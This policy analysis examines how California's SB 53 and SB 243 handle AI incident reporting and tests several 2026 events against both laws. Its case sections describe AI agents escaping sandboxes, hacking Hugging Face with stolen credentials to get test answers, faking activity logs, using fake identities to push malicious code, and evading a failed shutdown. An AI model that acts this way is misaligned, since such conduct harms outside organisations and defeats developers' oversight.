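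AB 1988 would have required operators to send a separate yearly report to the Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in 2028. The report would have covered all the credible crisis expressions they detected, the length and circumstances of each pause, and any action they took in response. This would have restored, in a broader form, the count of detected suicidal ideation that lawmakers cut from SB 243.

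Readers would have learned much more from the information on pauses than they can from a referral total. Suppose an operator had reported 1,000 pauses, and moderators had ended 400 of them immediately because the users were writing fiction or quoting songs. Readers could have estimated that about 40% of the pauses were false alarms, though they still would not have known how many crises the system missed.

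Two Assembly policy committees approved AB 1988 by votes of 14 to 0 and 16 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, and the full Assembly passed it in May. In June, Pellerin had three hearings in the Senate's privacy committee cancelled, and the bill died there, as Helms reported in July. Adam's Law was advancing at the same time and may have made AB 1988 seem less urgent, but its crisis protocol is for children. California still doesn't require a chatbot to stop, or a person to step in, when an adult repeatedly talks about suicide.

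## What happens to a report after it is filed

Cal OES must review every incident report that a frontier developer files, but the public can't request a copy, and SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES order the developer to fix anything. The Office of Suicide Prevention must put data from chatbot operators' reports on its website, but SB 243 doesn't require anyone to check the data. If a large frontier developer fails to report an incident, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The state would probably have to use the Unfair Competition Law, a general California law on business practices, against a smaller developer or a chatbot operator.

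### Review and sharing at Cal OES

SB 53 does not define "review" or set a deadline for it, so an official who read a report and took no further action would arguably have complied. Lawmakers seem to have expected officials to do more. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the reporting system as a way to get severe events "tracked and addressed in a timely manner".

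Cal OES has to respond to an incident with the powers it already had, though. Under state law, its cybersecurity center has a response team that leads the state's detection of and response to cyber threats. That team could help a hospital attacked with a stolen model. But SB 53 doesn't authorize Cal OES to question a developer's engineers, inspect a model or have it shut down. In November 2026, the Government Operations Agency recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California.

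Cal OES may send an incident report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". It must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. The permitted recipients do not include local governments or private companies, which might need the information most if a thief were about to use a stolen model against them. Cal OES could presumably still warn them in general terms without sharing the report.

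The Attorney General enforces SB 53 but does not automatically see the reports. To penalize a developer for reporting late, state lawyers need to know when the developer discovered the incident and when it told Cal OES. Cal OES may share this information with the state Department of Justice, since the department is surely an appropriate agency, but it doesn't have to.

The clause that lets Cal OES share incident reports does not mention the confidential summaries developers file about risk from internal use of their models. If a developer warned in a summary that an unreleased model had started getting around the company's monitoring, legislators might never hear about it.

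The public can't use the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law, to get incident reports, internal-risk summaries or whistleblowers' reports. The Legislature justified this by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason for secrecy during an attack or while a flaw remains open, but the exemption has no end date, and the reason is weaker once the developer has fixed the flaw. Developers can still publish their own accounts of incidents.

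### The yearly summary for lawmakers

Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The state's register of agency reports lists that day as the first due date and shows no report filed so far (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). SB 53 doesn't expressly require Cal OES to publish the report, but the register has a space for a link to each report, so the public will probably be able to read it.

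Cal OES will find it hard to make the summary both anonymous and useful. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a serious incident may already have been in the news. If the summary said that a model running a chemistry laboratory had caused a fire, many readers could guess the developer. Reporting only "one loss of control" would avoid this, but nobody could learn from it how to prevent another. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so a cautious official would have many reasons to keep the summary vague.

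The summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. It would not include the internal-risk summaries or any report from the public that Cal OES had not read. The Attorney General must produce a similar yearly report on whistleblowers' disclosures, also from 1 January 2027. If that report described several warnings about loss of control and Cal OES had received no incident reports, lawmakers would at least have a reason to ask questions.

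### How a federal rule can replace the state report

A frontier developer can follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's only after Cal OES adopts a regulation designating the federal rules as equivalent and the developer declares that it will use them.

California could make a voluntary federal standard binding on any developer that chose this route, because a guidance document can qualify and breaking the designated rules would violate SB 53. The developer could later withdraw its declaration and go back to reporting to the state. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions, for example because a new administration has weakened it.

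The federal route would spare companies from filing two reports on the same event. But if most developers reported only to federal agencies, Cal OES's yearly summary could show almost no incidents even in a year with many. Developers would probably keep sending the internal-risk summaries, because a different section of SB 53 requires them.

Cal OES does not name any designated federal rule on its page about SB 53, and there may be few it could designate. When Newsom announced the November recommendations, he accused the federal government of failing to create any meaningful oversight of AI, so he would have had trouble defending a decision by his own emergency office that federal reporting rules were as good as California's.

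Two other clauses could keep reports from reaching the state. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, or where federal law overrides it. For instance, a secrecy clause in a defense contract might prevent a developer from telling Cal OES about an incident involving a military version of its model.

### Publication without review

SB 243 gives the Office of Suicide Prevention a much simpler duty, which is to post data from operators' reports on its website. The law does not require the office to review the reports, investigate suspicious figures or tell anyone about an operator that seems to be doing badly. The office may do some of this anyway, and could presumably ask a company why its count tripled, but SB 243 would not require the company to answer.

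SB 243 doesn't set a deadline for posting the data or specify what to post. The office could publish each operator's name, count and protocols, or just a table of counts. It could also combine the counts into one statewide total, which would be nearly useless because operators count in different ways. Publishing the full reports would be much better, and fairly safe because SB 243 keeps users' personal information out of them.

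Unlike SB 53, SB 243 does not exempt reports from the Public Records Act, so a researcher could request the full reports if the office posted only the counts. Operators must already publish details of their suicide protocols on their websites, which could weaken a claim that their descriptions of how they detect suicidal messages contain trade secrets.

The office may also have trouble noticing who hasn't filed. SB 243 does not require operators to register, so there is no official list to compare with the reports. The office would notice if OpenAI or Character.AI didn't file, but not if a student's companion app with 3,000 users didn't.

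### Penalties under SB 53

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident can owe a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The same maximum applies if the developer fails to send or publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A large developer has over $500 million in yearly revenue, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of that. Several violations could add up, but a company that feared a scandal might still choose to keep quiet. The risk to its reputation if someone exposed the cover-up is probably a stronger deterrent.

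The penalty clause doesn't mention frontier developers with lower revenue, although they must report incidents too. Sparing small companies is a reasonable aim for rules on safety frameworks and risk assessments, but it is a poor reason to leave incident reporting without a penalty. A report takes little time to write, and an injury caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control is just as serious when the developer is a startup. The legislature could have set a lower maximum penalty for smaller developers.

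The Attorney General also has to find out about a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Outside groups can complain but can't make the state act. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

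### Who could sue over a missing chatbot report

SB 243 lets a person who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" sue the operator. The person can ask for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The right to sue works best for the rules that protect users directly. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to hurt himself and the operator had no suicide protocol, his parents could argue that the missing protocol caused the injury.

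A missing yearly report rarely injures anyone in this sense. The parents would have to show, roughly, that the report would have revealed an alarming number of crises, that they would have seen the figure, and that they would then have kept their son off the app. A research group might argue that being denied the information was itself an injury. Federal courts sometimes accept that argument when a statute entitles people to the information, but SB 243 requires the report to be sent to a state office, and a California court might well decide that this isn't enough.

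The Unfair Competition Law fills part of the gap. It prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and courts let plaintiffs base a claim on a breach of almost any other law. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue without showing that the practice hurt anyone. They can ask for a court order and up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice, so most would be no better off than under SB 243.

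If a court treated one missing report as one violation, $2,500 would matter little to a large operator. A court order to file the report would be more useful, because a company that ignored the order would be in contempt.

The same law might also reach small frontier developers. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report, and it expressly preserves remedies under existing law. A developer could object that the legislature deliberately spared small companies from penalties, and that a lawsuit under another statute would override that choice. The state probably has the better argument, but a court would have to decide.

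| Who failed to report | Claim under the reporting law itself | Claim under the Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Attorney General: up to $1 million per violation | Probably available to the Attorney General and some local government lawyers |
| Smaller frontier developer | No civil penalty | Probably available to the same officials, but less certain |
| Chatbot operator | A person whom the missing report injured: at least $1,000 per violation | Probably available to the same officials |

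On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which Cal OES had decided was not reportable under SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a statute on public nuisances, which are activities that endanger or disturb the community. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. Such claims don't require a death, an injury or a critical safety incident.

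Bonta had to seek the facts himself, and his office served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of obstructing its investigations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If these allegations are true, a legal power to demand information doesn't guarantee that the state gets it quickly. Cal OES doesn't have that power under SB 53.

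### Staff, money and the number of reports

The governor's budget proposal gave Cal OES two positions for SB 53 and the Department of Justice eight. The difference makes some sense because few events qualify as critical safety incidents, while a lawsuit against a large AI company can occupy several lawyers for years. Two people could easily read a handful of incident reports, but they might have more trouble with the internal-risk summaries. Five large developers on the default schedule would send 20 a year, and judging whether a developer has underestimated a model's risks takes technical knowledge.

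If lawmakers widened the definition of an incident, Cal OES would soon need more than two people to review reports, and a way to pick out the serious cases. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. A wider definition could require the state to review every such episode at every developer.

Cal OES also has a poor record of writing reports on time. After a disaster, it must produce an "after-action" report on how the response went. The state auditor found in 2019 that it had completed only eight such reports for 65 emergency proclamations between 2014 and 2018, according to LAist. An official in charge of improving the process said the agency had never finished one on time. This record suggests that lawmakers should check whether the first SB 53 summary is on time. It doesn't mean the summary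 will be late, because after-action reports are much harder to write than a short summary of incidents that companies have already described.

Cal OES does not appear to have announced how many SB 53 reports it received in 2026. Its page on the law has a confidential portal for incident reports and internal-risk summaries but does not give a count of either. But an official has publicly discussed one event. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the agency's Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a required report.

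The first yearly summary may provide a count of reported incidents, but a low count would not necessarily mean that few occurred, because many companies had little practice reporting them when SB 53 took effect. In December 2025, CalMatters wrote that only three of 13 AI companies in a Stanford group's study regularly reported incidents.

SB 243 came with no appropriation. The Department of Public Health said existing staff could handle the data, which is plausible if the Office of Suicide Prevention only copies figures onto a web page. Comparing operators' detection methods would take far more work, and perhaps machine learning expertise that a suicide prevention office has had little reason to hire. SB 53 requires Cal OES to set up a reporting system that collects specific information, but SB 243 doesn't require the Office of Suicide Prevention to create a form. The office would do well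 to create one before July 2027, with instructions on whether to count repeat notices and users outside California. Operators might not have to follow the instructions, but many would probably welcome them.

### Sharing between the two offices

Neither law requires Cal OES and the Office of Suicide Prevention to share reports. Cal OES may send the office an incident report if it considers the office's parent department an "appropriate" agency. SB 243 has no sharing clause, but Cal OES can read the publicly posted data.

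The offices are also indirectly connected through the cybersecurity center that receives SB 53 reports. The center's statute gives seats to the Attorney General's office and the Health and Human Services Agency, which includes the Department of Public Health. Officials there could alert each other to a shared problem, such as a thief using a stolen model to run a chatbot that urged people to kill themselves. But the center deals mainly with cyber threats, so a sudden rise in crisis referrals at an ordinary companion app probably wouldn't come up.

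## Real events tested against both laws

California would probably have learned nothing specific about the five events below from reports under SB 53 and SB 243, although some of the events might have added to a chatbot operator's yearly count of crisis referrals. The hardest to judge is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Cal OES decided it was not reportable, but evidence that the agents faked their activity logs makes that decision debatable.

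Some of these gaps might come from having two laws, and others from narrow definitions that a single law could also have. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a single statute that kept every word of both laws but sent all the reports to one office. If that office still wouldn't receive a report of an event, the gap comes from the definitions.

### Adam Raine's death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2026 analysis of AB 1988 summarizes allegations that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and advised him on methods. OpenAI has reportedly said that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one reply and say something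 harmful in the next.

Raine died more than eight months before either law took effect, so this test is hypothetical. SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report. One death is far below the 50-person threshold for catastrophic risk. The rule on loss of control requires only one death, but OpenAI could have changed or withdrawn the model at any time. A lawyer might still argue that OpenAI had lost control of a model that encouraged suicide, though most people would call such a chatbot badly designed rather than out of control. The model also may not have been trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

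If the same conversations had taken place in 2026, SB 243 would have required OpenAI to count any crisis referrals it gave Raine. That count could be much lower than 100, because a message urging someone to seek help, such as "Please talk to your parents," doesn't always direct them to a crisis service.

Even 100 notices would be a tiny share of ChatGPT's yearly total. The committee puts the number of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 560,000. OpenAI estimated that this was 0.07% of users, so ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. The 0.15% whose conversations showed suicidal planning or intent therefore came to about 1.2 million people. If each of them received one notice a week, the yearly total would be about 62 million, and Raine's 100 would be fewer than two in every million.

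A hundred notices to one teenager would suggest that the notices weren't working, but the state couldn't tell from a yearly total that they all went to one person. It also would not learn that Raine had died, that he was 16, or what else ChatGPT had told him. The draft that the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations analyzed included a second count, of how often a chatbot brought up suicide. That count might have revealed a wider problem with ChatGPT's behavior, but not Raine's death.

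This gap comes from the laws' definitions, so a single office receiving reports under both laws would still get the same yearly total. To learn about the death, California would need a rule requiring operators to report deaths they know are linked to their chatbots. Operators often don't know when a user dies, but OpenAI must have known about Raine's death by the time his family sued in August 2025. Under a 15-day deadline like SB 53's, the state would have learned of it within weeks.

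Privacy and First Amendment concerns were reasons to prefer a count of referrals, but they are not strong objections to a short report of a known death that leaves out the user's name and messages.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents a hacking challenge on simulated computer networks. To measure the agents' full abilities, it gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

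In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Because nobody was hurt, only SB 53's deception rule could apply, and the event would have to meet all of that rule's conditions.

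**"A frontier model that uses deceptive techniques."** Mythos 5 is probably a frontier model, if outside guesses about its training are right. Fake identities and edited posts are clearly deceptive.

The deception must be **"against the frontier developer,"** which is Anthropic here. The agent tried to deceive the maintainer and other users of GitHub, the platform that hosts the project. Even if it had deceived AISI's staff, AISI did not develop the model. The event doesn't seem to meet this condition.

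The event probably also fails the condition that the model act **"to subvert the controls or monitoring of its frontier developer."** AISI had already switched off Anthropic's filters, which it was allowed to do as a trusted tester. The agent used Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from, but did so to get around GitHub's restrictions. According to AISI, no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's systems.

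SB 53 excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior," but that exception probably wouldn't apply here. "This behavior" means deceiving the developer, whereas AISI was testing hacking skills and never told the agent to deceive anyone. Anthropic could point out that a faulty prompt in some runs made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI didn't intend that error, and the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the right instructions.

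The condition **"in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"** is the hardest to judge. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and malicious code in shared software can spread to everyone who installs it. AISI had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. However, the attacks failed and came from a small number of runs, and the public can't use the model in that configuration.

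AISI was also unsure whether the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. In its follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, which makes a belief that the scenario was fictional a weaker excuse. The agent's conduct arguably demonstrated greater catastrophic risk, but Anthropic had no duty to report it because the event did not meet two of the other conditions.

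The result would probably be different if Mythos 5 had used the same fake identities to get malicious code past an Anthropic engineer who was monitoring the model. One reason to treat that case as more serious is that a developer whose own model can fool it may be unable to enforce any other safeguard. But a model that manipulates strangers into running malicious code is also dangerous, and SB 53 requires a report only if the manipulation causes an injury or a catastrophe.

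The test's location made no difference under SB 53, which covers critical safety incidents involving a developer's frontier models wherever they happen. The test would not have appeared in a report under SB 243, because no user was in crisis.

California learned about the test when AISI published its findings on 4 August. If AISI had not published them, SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to tell the state. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had already disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic was most worried by a case in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anthropic blamed the model's recklessness and its tendency to dismiss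 evidence that it was on the real internet. Neither involves deceiving the developer, so SB 53 probably didn't cover these incidents either.

According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic responded to the AISI incident by calling for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. The company didn't discuss SB 53 in its response.

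### OpenAI's escapes in July and September

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills, run with the usual safety filters off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models could reach the outside world only through a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines on OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, so they broke into it, partly with stolen credentials.

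METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Nobody was injured, so the rule on deception is again the only one likely to apply. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't cover this one, because OpenAI designed it to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. KQED, however, reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

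The agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's summary of METR's findings. If they did this to hide their actions from OpenAI, they used deception against their developer's monitoring. Their unsupervised cyberattack on another company is fairly good evidence of increased catastrophic risk. On that reading, OpenAI should have reported the incident within 15 days of discovering it.

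OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to escape oversight, and that stealing test answers is little evidence of a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The first argument depends on why the agents altered the logs. The second is weaker, because the legal question is whether the model's conduct showed a greater risk of catastrophe, not whether one nearly happened.

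Cal OES gave lawmakers its decision on 10 August, before METR published its report, so officials may not have known about the logs. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That limit is sensible, but it doesn't explain why this incident did not qualify.

The state learned about the Hugging Face incident because both companies published accounts, but it can't rely on companies to do that. According to a Reuters investigation cited by Mission Local, autonomous agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website in May 2026, and the public did not hear about it for months.

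The second escape happened on 20 September, during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model gained limited internet access by finding a gap in OpenAI's filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

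The public doesn't know whether OpenAI reported this escape to California. Cal OES hasn't announced a report, and nobody could get one through a public records request. OpenAI probably had no duty to file. It had lost control of the model in the ordinary sense, but nobody was hurt. The deception rule would apply only if the model had deceived OpenAI, and a model can slip through a gap in a filter without deceiving anyone. The exception for tests doesn't apply because this was a training run.

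SB 53 also may not cover unfinished models. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model halfway through a large training run might not yet qualify. The definition of a frontier developer, however, includes companies that have only begun to train such a model. This suggests that lawmakers considered unfinished models but didn't clearly extend the incident rules to them.

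A month earlier, OpenAI had asked California to fix part of this problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation. But OpenAI proposed limiting serious incidents to conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face hack. In the September escape, the controls that failed were OpenAI's own, so the definition would probably not apply unless the model had threatened another organization's data.

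Without a wider rule, OpenAI could keep a failed shutdown system secret from the state, even though an emergency agency would have good reason to know about it. OpenAI might mention the failure in its regular summaries of risk from internal use, but SB 53 doesn't make clear whether training counts as internal use. Reports under SB 243 would include nothing about either escape. As with Raine and the UK test, combining the two laws into one statute with the same wording would leave the same gaps.

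### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and then herself. She also gravely wounded dozens, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which relied on press reports. Court filings allege that ChatGPT validated her violent ideas and helped her plan the attack. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but did not alert the Canadian police. After the shooting, the company discovered she had opened another account.

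Both laws were in effect by then. The committee's "dozens" is too vague to show whether more than 50 people were killed or seriously injured, but the number probably doesn't matter. The attacker did not use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the model did not evade anyone's control. The attack could still meet the definition of a catastrophic risk if the model, acting unsupervised, did something that would be murder if a human did it. Under California law, a person who knowingly helps a killer can be guilty of murder, so a lawyer might argue that planning advice qualifies. But the attacker was directing the conversations, which makes it hard to call the model's conduct unsupervised.

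The 24-hour warning rule wouldn't have helped either. It applies only to critical safety incidents, so SB 53 did not require OpenAI to warn anyone, even if its staff had thought an attack was likely.

SB 243 requires a referral when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, not when a user threatens someone else. If the attacker also told ChatGPT in 2026 that she wanted to die, OpenAI might have shown her a referral notice and added it to the yearly count, if it counts users outside California. The Office of Suicide Prevention would still not know that she had threatened other people. The state would also not learn that OpenAI had considered her dangerous enough to ban or that the ban had failed to keep her off the service.

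There are other cases like Tumbler Ridge. The committee lists seven in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to threats or violence against others, six of them involving ChatGPT. The suspect in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT before and during the attack, including questions about when the student union was busiest. None of the seven cases seems to qualify as a critical safety incident, mainly because a person, not a model, committed the violence.

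Under AB 1988, the failed bill on crisis pauses, a company's moderators could have notified the authorities about repeated threats to others. OpenAI's enforcement policy, as the committee quotes it, lists responses such as warnings and account bans but doesn't mention calling the police.

A duty to report every violent message would be a mistake, because novelists write about murder, angry people exaggerate, and a police visit can itself be dangerous. Companies could instead be required to tell a suitable authority when they have reviewed an account and banned its owner over a credible threat. This would produce far fewer false alarms, because the review would already have ruled out much of the fiction and exaggeration.

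Senator Steve Padilla built SB 243 around suicide, and lawmakers do not seem to have explained publicly why it leaves out threats to others.

### Gaps from definitions and gaps from the split

All five events would escape reporting under the imaginary single statute as easily as they do under the two real laws, although different offices might interpret the Hugging Face evidence differently. So the wording of the statutes matters much more than their number.

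| Event | Wording that keeps it out | Change that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine's death | SB 53 requires a much larger disaster; SB 243 counts only referrals | Report any death that an operator knows is linked to its chatbot |
| UK test of Mythos 5 | The model must deceive its own developer | Include deception of outsiders during an unauthorized cyberattack |
| Hugging Face hack | Possibly none, if the faked logs deceived OpenAI | Include any break-in at another organization |
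| September escape | Loss of control must cause death or injury | Include escapes from containment and failed shutdowns |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | SB 53 covers only three kinds of model conduct; SB 243 covers only suicide and self-harm | Report bans over credible threats of violence |

SB 53's narrowness was partly a political choice. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with Newsom on a meaningful bill "that he would sign". In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch". Lawmakers also seem to have expected more time before companies met the law's reporting thresholds. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August 2026 hearing that no frontier company met them when the law passed, according to Mission Local.

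The split could matter more when one event involves both suicide and mass violence. The 2026 committee analysis describes Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025 after developing a delusional romance with Google's Gemini. The chatbot allegedly sent him on missions, and on one he was armed and close to carrying out a mass-casualty attack. He died before the laws took effect, and neither would have required a report of that mission.

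If Gemini had instead given a suicidal user expert help with a nerve agent, and he had used it to kill 60 people, Google would have to report the attack to Cal OES and include any crisis referrals he received in its yearly count for the Office of Suicide Prevention. Neither office would necessarily know that the other had information about the same man. That gap does come from having two recipients, but merging them would only partly close it, because the count wouldn't show which referrals were his and the single office would still have to ask Google.

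## The case for separate laws and the case for one

The best argument for keeping SB 53 and SB 243 separate is that companion chatbot laws have broader political support than frontier safety laws. In 2026, 14 states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, including eight states under full Republican control, while only Illinois joined California and New York in passing a frontier safety law. The best argument for combining them is that no office sees everything a company reports, but California could fix much of that without merging the laws.

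Hardly anyone has argued directly about merging these two laws. Most of the arguments for and against it come from related disputes, such as whether federal law should override state AI laws and whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms.

### One statute, one recipient or one format

Lawmakers could put both reporting duties in one statute, send all the reports to one office, or have companies use one reporting format. They could do any of these without the others.

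The European Union's AI Act is a single statute that requires incident reports to different authorities. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, contrast its comprehensive approach with the American state bills of 2025, which typically dealt with one or two kinds of harm. Under the EU law, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report to national authorities. Both groups use the same definition of a serious incident, which includes a single death and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

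Under SB 53, employees can warn California's Attorney General about catastrophic risk, and under Adam's Law, the office will also receive audit summaries and consumer complaints about chatbots. It doesn't automatically get SB 53's incident reports or SB 243's referral counts, but lawmakers could change that by adding a sentence to each law.

With a shared format, every report would include the same basic facts, such as the product and the model's name and version. If Cal OES learned that a model had deceived its developer, and the Office of Suicide Prevention saw a jump in referrals from a chatbot running on the same model, officials could link the two reports. Cal OES could ask for the model's name now, but the Office of Suicide Prevention probably can't require it, because SB 243 limits what a yearly report may contain.

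| Change | What it would improve | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| One statute | Lawmakers could reconcile the definitions in one place | Reports could still go to different offices |
| One recipient | The same staff could read incident reports and referral counts | A count would still reveal nothing about any one conversation |
| One format | Officials could match reports about the same model | Each office would see only its own reports unless they shared them |

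### Expertise and deadlines

One argument for sending reports to separate offices is that each has expertise in its own kind of harm. Howell (2026) makes a general version of this argument in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank. Howell writes that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that frontier developers can't do it alone. By the same reasoning, people who understand suicide should read reports about suicidal users, and people who understand disasters should prepare for attacks on the power grid.

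California's two offices only partly match their subjects. Cal OES knows more about cyberattacks than about deceptive models, and the Office of Suicide Prevention had never supervised companies. A single office could also hire or consult experts in both subjects.

New York's choice of agency suggests that even catastrophic risk has no obvious regulator. The state's frontier law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sends incident reports to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. That experience is useful when a model is stolen, but not when a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

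A related argument for separate laws is that emergencies and routine counts need different forms and deadlines. They do, because an official trying to stop an attack has no use for last year's total of crisis referrals, but one statute can contain several deadlines. SB 53 already combines 24-hour warnings, 15-day incident reports and quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death.

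The laws' different confidentiality rules are a better reason for caution about merging them. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public, while SB 243 requires the Office of Suicide Prevention to post data from operators' reports. A merged law would need to preserve both rules, because applying one to every report might hide the referral counts or expose details that could help an attacker.

Separate statutes are also easier for small companies to follow. A student who runs a companion app, for example, can comply with SB 243 without reading rules about chemical weapons and stolen model weights.

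### Separate bills and separate coalitions

Separate bills can attract different supporters. Companion chatbots were the most active area of state AI regulation in 2026, with more than 100 bills, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. California and New York passed the only two companion-chatbot laws of 2025. In 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed companion-chatbot or similar laws. Only California, New York and Illinois, all run by Democrats, have passed frontier safety laws.

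A joint bill failed in Utah in 2026. HB 286, proposed by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and for protecting children. The White House told Utah lawmakers in February that it opposed the bill. Lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee introduced similar bills. Illinois was still only the third state with a frontier safety law that July, so neither bill had passed in that form.

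The Utah case doesn't prove that joining the two subjects killed the bill. The White House opposed state regulation of frontier developers in general, so it probably would have fought a bill on catastrophic risk alone. But the success of chatbot laws in eight Republican states suggests that Fiefia's child-protection rules would have had a better chance in a separate bill.

In California the coalitions overlapped more. Several groups backed both SB 53 and the original SB 243, although Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California withdrew their support for SB 243 before the final votes. Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, also supported the bill that became Adam's Law and urged lawmakers to strengthen it, according to a July 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Senate had already passed that bill 39–0.

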